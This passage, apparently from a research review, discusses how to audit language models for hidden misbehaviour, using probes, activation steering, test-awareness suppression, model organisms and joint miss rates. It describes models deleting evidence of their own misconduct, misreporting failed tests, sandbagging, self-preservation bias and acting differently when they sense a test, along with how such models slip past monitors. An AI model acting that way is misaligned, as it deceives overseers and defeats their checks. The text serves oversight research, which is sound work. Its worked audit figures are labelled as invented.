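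Pushes of equal length can also disrupt a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength $c$ of each direction $v$ until it had about the same effect on unrelated prompts $x$, measured by

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

$p$ and $p_{cv}$ are the model's predictions without and with steering, and KL divergence measures how much they differ. At equal $\kappa$, the chosen direction shifted the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average, and none of the 320 random directions shifted it as much.

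A stricter control rebuilds the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping which example in each pair counts as sycophantic. Four of 320 rebuilt directions beat the real one, so the real direction failed the study's 1% significance threshold. But all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, so they were partly the same direction. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the result so readers can see what the control could rule out. Their main evidence comes from one behaviour at one layer.

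### Models that refuse but are close to complying

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues showed that two models can pass the same audit and still differ greatly in how easily an intervention makes them harmful. They took three open-weight models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and built a "dissociated" version of each, which refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies after a small shift in its activations at a middle layer. They also trained an openly harmful version of each model for reference.

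Ordinary tests didn't reveal the difference between the dissociated models and their bases. The dissociated models complied with 0 to 5% of 60 direct harmful requests, and their bases with 0 to 13%. Both kinds of model answered nearly all harmless questions. On 15 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the dissociated Llama complied five times and its base never did, but for Gemma the base complied more often. With so few prompts, chance could explain both results.

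A probe didn't reveal it either. The researchers trained a probe on each base model to separate refusals from compliant answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. Its AUROC was almost exactly 1.0 on both versions.

For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers then searched for a change to the middle layer's activations that would make the model comply. They limited the change to 6% of the typical size of an activation at that layer. The table compares these optimised changes with random ones of the same size. The last column gives the Latent Vulnerability Score, their measure of how much safety a model loses for a given amount of change.

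| Model | Version | Complied after optimised change | Complied after random change | Latent Vulnerability Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 3% | 1% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Dissociated | 54% | 0% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | 9% | 5% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dissociated | 86% | 1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Base | 48% | 12% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Dissociated | 82% | 7% | 0.22 |

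The Qwen rows show why an auditor needs a comparison model. The ordinary Qwen already complied with nearly half the requests. Without that baseline, the dissociated Qwen's 82% would look almost as alarming as Llama's 86%.

Steering along one fixed direction gave an even sharper result. In the dissociated Gemma, a 6% push at layer 13 of 26 raised compliance from 0 to 96%, while the same push at any other layer had no effect. However, the researchers had built the weakness around that direction, so the optimised search is better evidence because it had to find a way to make the model comply without being given one.

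Other interventions also revealed the weakness. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the dissociated versions reached 80% compliance within five training steps, while their base models took 10 to 25. An automated search for text to add to the prompt succeeded on 52% of requests for the dissociated Llama, compared with 16% for its base, so at least in that model, someone could also exploit the weakness through the prompt.

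### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Let $S$ be a harmlessness score from a separate model, with higher values for safer answers. Let $y$ be the ordinary answer to a request $x$, and $y'$ the answer after adding a change $\delta$ to the activations at layer $\ell$. The score for that request is

$$\text{LVS}_\ell(x) = \frac{\max(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0)}{\log(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2) + 0.0001}.$$

The numerator is the loss of safety, counted as zero if the answer became safer. The denominator grows with the size of the change, and the small constant prevents division by zero. If harmlessness falls from 2 to 1, the score is about 0.43 for a change of length 9 and about 0.22 for a change of length 99, using natural logarithms. A model's overall score is the median over all requests, so a few extreme answers have little effect on it.

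A low score doesn't show that a model is safe. The openly harmful models scored near zero because their ordinary answers were already harmful, leaving no safety to lose. An auditor has to read the score alongside the model's ordinary behaviour. The size of a model's activations also affects the score, so the score is useful for comparing versions of one model but not Gemma with Llama. Qwen's dissociated version had a higher median score than the base, but a request-by-request comparison couldn't rule out that there was no real difference.

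### Closeness to harm

The probe in this study had learned to separate refusals from compliant answers, and it correctly classified the answers it was given as refusals. That result supported the conclusion that the model refused these requests, but concluding that the model was hard to turn harmful would have been a false clearance.

The importance of that second claim depends on who can alter the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it or edit its activations. Users of a coding agent that runs on a company's servers can't do either, although the company might bring out a nearby behaviour by accident if it fine-tunes the model later.

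Jiang and colleagues conclude that an audit has to intervene as well as observe. Their measurements suggest that reading the activations in a better place could also have revealed the problem, without any intervention. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the dissociated models' middle-layer activations had moved 98 to 99% of the way from the base model's average to the harmful version's. They moved most or much of the way back by the final layer. The probe missed this because it read the tokens of the answer. But the researchers needed the harmful version of each model to find the direction of this shift, and an auditor wouldn't have one without fine-tuning the model first.

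The researchers built the weakness on purpose, so the study proves that such models can exist but doesn't show how common they are. They also looked for natural cases in five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the four with ordinary safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B complied with clearly more harmful requests under a targeted push (16 of 60) than under a random one (8 of 60). The fifth model, Dolphin, is a version of Llama without safety guardrails, and it complied with most requests whatever the researchers did.

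None of the four came close to the dissociated models, but four is a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all released models, the result would be compatible with up to 53% of models having the weakness.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the steering experiment that brought out misbehaviour in that model. To approximate how it would act outside a test, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario."

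The main test had 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Without steering, its responses expressed suspicion of a test in over 80% of the scenarios, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these suspicions less frequent. The misbehaviour rate rose to 8 or 9% with the most effective directions suppressed, but stayed between 0 and 5% for most directions. Steering with ten random features of the same size as the other features produced no misbehaviour.

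In one scenario, the model works for a company and finds that a compliance scan is about to expose its own misconduct. It normally refuses to delete the evidence and doesn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the activation direction that contrasts testing with conversation, it deleted the evidence. The model may have been refusing because it recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that usually precedes such an act, so Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its thinking.

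Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with different directions and tests, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Directions suppressed | Change in misaligned behaviour | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 14 | From 0% to at most 8–9% on 100 tempting scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Four from prompts, plus several features | Modest rise in automated audits; slight rise on a blackmail test | Similar but weaker in the audits; none on blackmail |
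| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Four | Moderate rise in automated audits for one direction | Much smaller |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | Three | Moderate rise in automated audits for all three | Smaller or not significant |

In Opus 4.5, steering with the random control features also made behaviour somewhat worse, so Anthropic attributed part of the rise to steering itself. It found no significant change in either Opus 4.5's or Opus 4.6's scores on a multiple-choice biology test. This is some evidence that steering left general ability intact, but such a test may not detect damage to the longer reasoning a model needs when it decides whether to delete files.

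For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a more closely matched control than random features. The researchers used the same method to find the control directions as they had for the test-awareness directions, but applied it to pairs of similar sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

The rises mostly involved helping users or developers with harmful requests. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that steering had its largest effect on cooperation with human misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception even with steering. But when Anthropic suppressed the same three directions in Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic also steered Claude Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded, which changed how the model communicated in coding environments.

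A model that behaves worse when its test awareness is suppressed won't necessarily behave as badly in use. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may use the suspicion of a test to recognise attempts at misuse. If so, that suspicion would also protect the model against real misuse, and suppressing it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A direction could also combine test awareness with ethical restraint, so that suppressing the direction weakens both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely for Sonnet 4.5 because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

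Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios without steering, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the interventions. On a research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, while the steered Sonnet 4.5 did so only a few percent of the time. But an earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 when the researchers suppressed its test awareness. Anthropic infers that part of the improvement in later training probably came from recognising tests, and part was genuine.

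*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence from Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. Suppressing test awareness left the model's self-preservation rate nearly unchanged, but steering along the same direction to increase awareness reduced the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Because the direction can affect the behaviour, the lack of change under suppression is more informative than it would be for a direction with no known effect. But words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered responses, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

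### Why no change is weak evidence

Suppose the auditor suppresses one test-awareness direction in the coding agent, reruns the thousand bug reports, and still finds no false ones. The agent may be honest whether or not anyone is testing it, or it may still recognise the test by other means. For example, one representation might respond to artificial-looking bug reports and another to the absence of a real user, and either might be enough to keep the agent honest. Suppressing only the first would then change nothing. Even if there were no second representation, self-repair could hide the effect of the suppression.

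Opus 4.6 shows that a model can still suspect a test after an attempt to suppress that suspicion. On the blackmail test, suppressing one direction in the model's activations almost stopped it from writing that it suspected a test. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a model that interprets activations in words, to look for signs of suspicion that the model hadn't voiced. These signs became less common but remained fairly frequent. An auditor who counted only written suspicion would have thought the suppression had removed nearly all of the model's suspicion.

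*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the problem easier to measure by using a model that produces a known marker in response to signs of a test. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. Steering its activations reduced the marker less, even with the best method the researchers found. Changing the prompt may therefore work better when an auditor can make it convincing, though a model that has learned to distrust such assurances might respond differently.

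Finding no change after suppressing one direction may be only weak evidence that an agent would stay honest outside tests. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is honest only because it recognises tests. Let $q$ be the chance that suppressing the direction would expose such an agent, and assume that a genuinely honest agent would stay honest. By Bayes' rule, finding no change lowers the risk to 2.4% if $q$ is 90%, but only to 16% if $q$ is 25%. A $q$ of 25% is plausible, since only one of Anthropic's four directions clearly changed the behaviour of Opus 4.6. An auditor who had picked one of the four at random would have had a three in four chance of missing the effect.

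### Repeating the test with other directions

If four directions each had a 25% chance of exposing the agent, and their failures were independent, finding no change with any of them would lower the risk from 20% to about 7%. If they all failed for the same reason, the risk would only fall to 16%. The auditor therefore needs directions that are unlikely to fail together. Two of the four directions for Opus 4.6 came from the same set of system prompts, which makes them less informative than two from unrelated sources. Anthropic took these prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. They were a sensible choice because, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), that study found that changing activations can make a model act more as it would in deployment.

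An auditor could derive one direction for test awareness from contrasting prompts, another from features that are active when the model writes that it suspects a test, and a third from differences between test transcripts and real traffic. The auditor should also check whether changing activations along each direction reduces signs of awareness that remain after changing them along the others.

The auditor should suppress the directions together as well as separately, because one representation may be enough when another is missing. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 on its scale because that was roughly the most the model could take before its outputs became strange. Combined suppression has to stay within a similar limit, which restricts how strongly the auditor can suppress each direction. The random control should combine the same number of directions at the same total strength.

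Testing several directions also makes a positive result more convincing. If directions from unrelated sources all cause the coding agent to hide failed tests, it is less likely that they all happen to weaken honesty as a side effect. But an auditor who tries 14 directions and reports only the worst result is more likely to find a bad one by chance, so the fair comparison is with the worst result from 14 random directions.

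To estimate $q$ itself, the auditor would need agents known to misreport tests only when they don't recognise an audit. Applying the same suppression to these agents would show how often it exposes the misreporting, but agents trained for this purpose may be easier to expose than one that learned to hide its failures on its own.

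## What should a combined internal and behavioural audit require?

The tests an audit needs depend on the claim it has to support. Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several. It can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically, and a moderate signal is enough because auditors can follow it up with other tools. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

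Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far from achievable. They tried many training sets, probe designs and settings, but their best single-layer detector that didn't read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. They also think a developer could probably train a model to have harmful goals that it isn't aware enough of to report, and even a perfect lie detector would miss such goals.

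Clearing the coding agent requires more than the weak hope but less than the strong one. The auditor needn't establish what the agent believes, because the claim that it doesn't misreport tests is about its behaviour. But the weak hope only justifies following up alarms. To treat the absence of an alarm as evidence, the auditor needs a miss rate that holds for this agent, which the strong hope also requires.

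### From a measured miss rate to a claim about use

Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument needed to support a strong claim, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The argument begins with a game in which a red team builds models that lie and a blue team tries to identify the lies without raising too many false alarms. The game measures the share of lies the blue team misses, and the rest of the argument has to show that this share is no higher for the real model.

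If there was a 20% chance beforehand that the model has the goal, and the detector misses 20% of models that have it and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, then a negative result lowers the risk to 4.8%. But the 20% miss rate is hard to trust. If there is a one-in-five chance that the detector cannot detect the goal in the real model at all, the effective miss rate is 36% and the remaining risk is 8.3%.

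Cooney and colleagues name several steps that nobody can yet support. The red team has to prove what its models believe, so it can use only lies that some method already exposes, and these may be easier to detect than the lies in a real audit. It may also have to discard doubtful cases and keep those where the belief shows up in many other contexts.

The argument also assumes that the model doesn't make its lies easier to detect during the evaluation. Cooney and colleagues see some hope here, because anyone can check whether a model has evaded a detector. A red team could train its models directly against this strategic behaviour. Nobody appears to have tried this with lie detectors, and the training might weaken the evidence about what the models believe.

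The red team has to push its models towards undetectable lying at least as hard as ordinary development might push a frontier model. Red teams have much less computing power and data than frontier developers, and less freedom to change how a model is trained, but letting them train against the detector may partly make up for this. Catching a deployed model in a lie wouldn't solve this problem, because researchers have no principled way to generalise from the lies they catch to the ones they miss.

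### When two tests miss the same models

Adding a behavioural test can lower the miss rate without perfecting the detector. If an auditor clears an agent only when both tests find nothing, a false clearance requires both to miss. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of unsafe models that each test misses, and $k$ the correlation between their misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + k\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

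The table uses miss rates of 30% and 20%, a prior risk of 5%, and a combined audit that wrongly flags 2% of safe models.

| Correlation of misses | Both tests miss | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | Risk left after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 1.1% |

At a correlation of 0.76, the highest possible with these miss rates, every model that gets past the better test also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker test adds only false alarms. The audit would also fail to meet the limit of 0.19 in Kaur's example of a cautious regulator.

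Misses become correlated when the same models are hard for both tests. Suppose each test misses 5% of the easier half of unsafe models, and the two tests miss 55% and 35% of the harder half. The overall miss rates are again 30% and 20%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, both tests miss almost 10% of unsafe models, rather than the 6% expected if misses were independent overall.

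A model that never misbehaves during the audit is hard to catch with either a deception probe or a transcript reader. The two tests may also share a weakness because of how researchers built them. For example, if the training examples for both contain only lies that are evident from the written reasoning, both may miss lies that leave no sign there.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded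 if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. With this tool, the success rate reached 86.6% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The gains were modest on models trained on example conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession.

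Results were similar for tools that read or change activations. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the milder training, but left it at about 34% on models trained with conversations. Internal tools therefore helped least on the models that were hardest to audit from outputs, as expected if internal and behavioural misses are correlated.

A weaker tool can still be a useful addition if it fails on different models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. But the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone, while its successes on a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

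Across these two behaviours, each method missed about 40% of the time. If attempts are independent within a behaviour, the methods would both miss 14.5% of the time, slightly less than the 15.6% we get by multiplying their average miss rates. These two behaviours contrast unusually strongly, so the correlation between the methods' misses could well be higher across all 14 behaviours.

To measure the joint miss rate, an auditor runs both tests on the same model organisms and calculates the fraction that get past both. Comparing this rate with $m_1m_2$ shows whether the misses are correlated. A precise estimate requires many organisms. If 15 out of 100 get past both tests, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 9% to 24%, so the true rate could exceed the limit of 0.19. Organisms with the same hidden behaviour are also not fully independent, so 56 models with 14 behaviours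 provide less evidence than 56 unrelated ones.

### Comparing pairs of runs

Some behaviours can't be identified from a single run, however good the test. An agent sandbags if it does worse than it would under other conditions, so the evidence is a difference between two runs. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that reads only one:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{TV}.$$

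TV is the total variation distance between the records that safe and unsafe systems produce. It is 0 if both produce the same records equally often, and 1 if their records never overlap. An agent that reports test failures honestly only because it recognises an audit produces the same reports as an honest agent. TV is then 0, so nobody can use those reports to tell the two agents apart better than by guessing. The agents' activations might still differ, which is one of the best reasons to include internal evidence.

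Xu tested nine language models as monitors on a related problem, in which an assistant serving several customers may have revealed one customer's data to another. The monitors scored 50.4% when told to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different. They scored 90.0% when Xu ran the assistant again with different data and gave them an explicit rule for comparing the answers. The rule mattered too, since monitors that saw the correct stored value but had no rule scored only 68.2%.

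Comparing runs is harder when a model words its answers differently each time. In one of Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested piece of information caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that checked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers. An auditor of the coding agent therefore has to decide beforehand what to compare across runs, such as whether the report matches the test log and whether the agent edited any tests. Small differences in frequency also take many runs to detect, and a difference half as large takes about four times as many.

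The pairs can contain unintended clues. Two leading language models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark, but a simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this overturned three of the findings.

### A proposed standard

The following standard is a synthesis of the evidence from the studies discussed so far, not a rule that a regulator or company has issued. An auditor who clears a model should:

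1. State the behaviour, the model version and the conditions of use that the verdict covers. A probe for strategic deception can be right to stay silent about an agent that misreports tests by reflex, so "no deception" is too vague a claim to check.
2. Report recall for each type of the behaviour at a threshold fixed beforehand, with intervals, and measure false alarms on honest cases from the same situations. An average can hide a type that the probe mostly misses, and a false-alarm rate measured on everyday requests may not hold in the audit.
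3. Keep whole types of the behaviour out of training and tuning. In Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits, probes did far worse on new types of lie than on the type they were trained on.
4. Change the model's activations as well as reading them, with random and matched controls and a comparison model. A probe and ordinary tests failed to reveal the weakness in Jiang and colleagues' "dissociated" models.
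5. Test behaviour in varied contexts, including pairs that differ only in whether the situation looks like a test. A single run can't show that the model would behave the same way elsewhere.
6. Count joint misses on model organisms that the developers of the tests haven't seen. Multiplying separate miss rates gives too low a figure if the misses are correlated.
7. Repeat the validation after further training. Fine-tuning seems to have made Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe less reliable, for example.
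8. Give the verdict as "not detected under these tests", along with the joint miss rate, instead of "absent". The tests can't rule out a type of behaviour that none of the organisms had.

When recall is low for one type, the auditor should find out why before training another probe, because better training can't help if the necessary information is missing. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate three possible reasons for a system's poor decisions: the internal features it reads may lack the necessary information, the rules it is allowed to use may be too simple, or its training may have fitted those rules badly.

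In one example, two requests to a small model, SmolLM2, produced the same readings on two selected features. The best response was to help with one request and refuse the other, which involved fabricating supporting documents. On a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, choosing a response to each request separately would give an average loss of 0.05. A controller given only those features and the safety policy had to treat both requests alike, and its lowest possible loss was about 0.31.

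Li and Shen chose this pair as an illustration. Across their full test sets, relying on the two features raised the lowest possible loss by 0.03 to 0.12. If a deception feature had the same value on honest and false test reports, an auditor of the coding agent would likewise have to monitor something else.

### One audit worked through

The company wants to release version 3 of its coding agent. The auditor defines the behaviour as telling a user that a test passed when it failed, didn't run or no longer exists. The verdict will cover bug-fixing tasks of up to four hours.

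An independent team fine-tunes 100 versions of the agent to misreport tests in four ways, along with 100 honest versions for comparison. The internal test uses a probe and also suppresses several test-awareness directions, with controls. The behavioural test compares reports with the log on pairs of tasks, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like ordinary work. The auditor fixes all thresholds in advance and trains the probe without examples from two of the four types. The results, which are invented, are:

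| How the model misreports | Models | Internal test missed | Behavioural test missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a failed test passed | 25 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Says a skipped test ran | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't mention a deleted test | 25 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Misreports only when it sees no sign of a test | 25 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 | 15 |

The combined audit also wrongly flags 2 of the 100 honest models. The overall joint miss rate is 15%, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.5, but the rate varies greatly by type of model. Both tests miss 3 of the 75 models of the first three types, which misreport whether or not they see signs of a test (4%, with an interval of about 1% to 11%). They miss 12 of the 25 models of the last type, which misreport only when they see no such signs (48%, with an interval of about 28% to 69%). The audit therefore meets Kaur's limit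 of 19% for the first three types and fails it for the last, wherever in these intervals the true rates lie.

The auditor then tests the real agent. Tests fail in only about 30 of 1,000 ordinary bug reports, and an agent that admitted all 30 failures could still misreport up to 9.5% of failures. The auditor therefore uses harder tasks to collect 300 independent failures in each half of the pairs. The agent admits all 600, which puts the misreporting rate below 1% in each context by the rule of three. The probe raises no more alarms than it did on the honest models, and suppressing test awareness produces no false reports.

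The clearance lowers a prior risk of 5% to 0.2% if the only danger is an agent that misreports regardless of whether it sees signs of being tested. The risk falls only to 2.5% if the danger is instead an agent that misreports only when it sees no such signs. The auditor doesn't know how likely each kind is, so the verdict gives both miss rates: "The audit did not detect false test reports in version 3 on bug-fixing tasks of up to four hours. The combined tests missed 3 of 75 models that misreport regardless of context and 12 of 25 that misreport only when they see no sign of being tested."

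This wouldn't justify releasing the agent without further checks. But the company can automatically compare reports with test logs after release, a check that doesn't depend on whether the agent recognises an audit. If the company later fine-tunes the agent for a new programming language, the verdict no longer applies, and the auditor has to give the organisms the same extra training and measure the joint misses again.

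### How current practice compares

Companies already combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One supporting claim relies on the alignment assessment. The others rely on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, and how Anthropic trained the models in question. The report rates the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence. How far the combined evidence justifies "very unlikely" depends on whether one hidden problem could make several of these lines of evidence misleading at once.

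The report nearly meets the proposed standard on scope. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and it acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

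A review of this kind can check whether a company has stated its claim clearly and whether the reported evidence supports it. It doesn't cover the rest of the proposed standard, because reviewers who see only a report can't measure recall, run controlled interventions or count joint misses. The same applies to METR's (2026) earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, although METR had an unredacted report and other materials. METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

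Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos 5.2 already combines internal and behavioural evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge rated how strongly the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. In 43% of transcripts, the rating was high enough that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In November, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Paired contexts could help provide that estimate.

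AuditBench and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI cover different parts of the proposed standard. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories to the July 2025 text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and that evaluation should continue throughout a model's life.

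The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring methods, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, that minimise both underestimation of a model's abilities and deception by the model during evaluation. A safety framework template from METR (2025), partly derived from the Code, also calls for internal and external validity, reproducibility, open-ended testing and safety margins.

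| Proposed requirement | AuditBench | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated behaviour and scope | Requires: each model has one of 14 described behaviours | Requires an estimate for each systemic risk |
| Recall by type at a fixed threshold | Gives success by behaviour, but omits false alarms on honest models | Omits: requires strong methods but sets no miss rate |
| Types held out of training | Permits: developers tuned tools on 6 of the 14 behaviours | Permits |
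| Interventions with controls | Permits: steering is one of the tools | Permits |
| Varied and paired contexts | Requires varied contexts and permits pairs | Requires methods that minimise deception, and permits pairs |
| Joint misses on unseen organisms | Permits: all tools run on the same models | Permits |
| Revalidation after retraining | Omits | Requires evaluation throughout the model's life |
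| "Not detected" instead of "absent" | Omits: every model has a hidden behaviour | Permits |

The investigator in AuditBench knows that every model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an audit identifies that behaviour, but not how often it wrongly clears a model. The benchmark could then measure both if it added models without hidden behaviours and let the investigator answer "nothing found". AuditBench does test the whole audit process, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which revealed useful evidence on their own often didn't help the investigator. The investigator sometimes made little use of a tool, couldn't separate the signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. An auditor should therefore measure the recall of the complete audit as well as the probe's.

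The Code is stricter about who carries out evaluations than about how they measure misses. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators unless a company can't find a qualified one or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark performance. This is risky because ordinary tests barely distinguished Jiang and colleagues' dissociated models from their base models. The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, so it permits access to activations without clearly guaranteeing it.

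### Cost, access and realistic test models

One objection to the proposed standard is its cost, which would probably come more from building and checking new organisms than from running investigations. The independent team has to keep replacing the organisms because developers can tune their tests to any set they have seen. AuditBench's 13 sets of tools, each used 16 times on each of 56 models, add up to 11,648 investigations, but automated investigators ran them, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained small add-ons to an existing model instead of retraining it completely. Xu's whole study took about 27,000 model calls and cost around $6.

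Several audits can share the cost. Cooney and colleagues argue that better organisms would help many auditing methods, and that improving them may be worth more than work that benefits only lie detectors. A company could also reserve the full procedure for major releases and serious harms. METR's template allows this, with separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations. If a complete and reliable record exists, as with the test log, comparing every report with it may be a better use of money than building a more elaborate probe. Internal tests are more useful for behaviour that leaves no such record.

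A company may also refuse to give outsiders its model weights, because a leak could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead run their own organism designs and test code on the company's computers, provided that they see the complete results and the company can't tune its tests to the designs beforehand.

Access for outsiders is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also said that evaluators need to understand how evaluations can go wrong and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company.

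Giving auditors more access doesn't guarantee that the public can check their results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it covered AI research rather than misalignment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

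METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Misalignment auditors should have at least the same right, and they should also publish how many model organisms of each type they used and how many the tests missed. Those counts reveal little about how a company trains its models, and readers need them to judge how much to trust a clearance.

The objection about test models is harder to answer. The open-weight model organisms that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, including AuditBench's, lack the evidence of belief that the strong hope requires. The weights of one of the best-verified organisms, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of pleasing its reward system, aren't public. Cooney and colleagues trained their own organisms on conversations generated with a prompt, but real deception could arise at any stage of training and look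 different inside the model.

Red teams could build better model organisms by checking that they hold the intended belief. Cooney and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of a belief in a model's behaviour, in its activations and in how its developers instilled the belief, though they don't consider any one of these sufficient. They also warn against changing a belief while testing for it. For example, starting the model's answer with "The answer is" probably leaves its belief intact, but supplying part of the answer might not. For a claim about behaviour, the red team only needs to show that the organism misbehaves, not that it holds a particular belief.

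The red team should also instil the behaviour in several ways, since AuditBench's results depended heavily on the training method, and should train some organisms to evade the auditor's own tests. If joint misses rise sharply on those organisms, the auditor has a more realistic figure for a model that has learned to hide. Even without a rise, the real agent may have learned to hide in a way the red team didn't think of, so the auditor should treat the measured joint miss rate as a minimum for any agent that might be trying to evade the audit.
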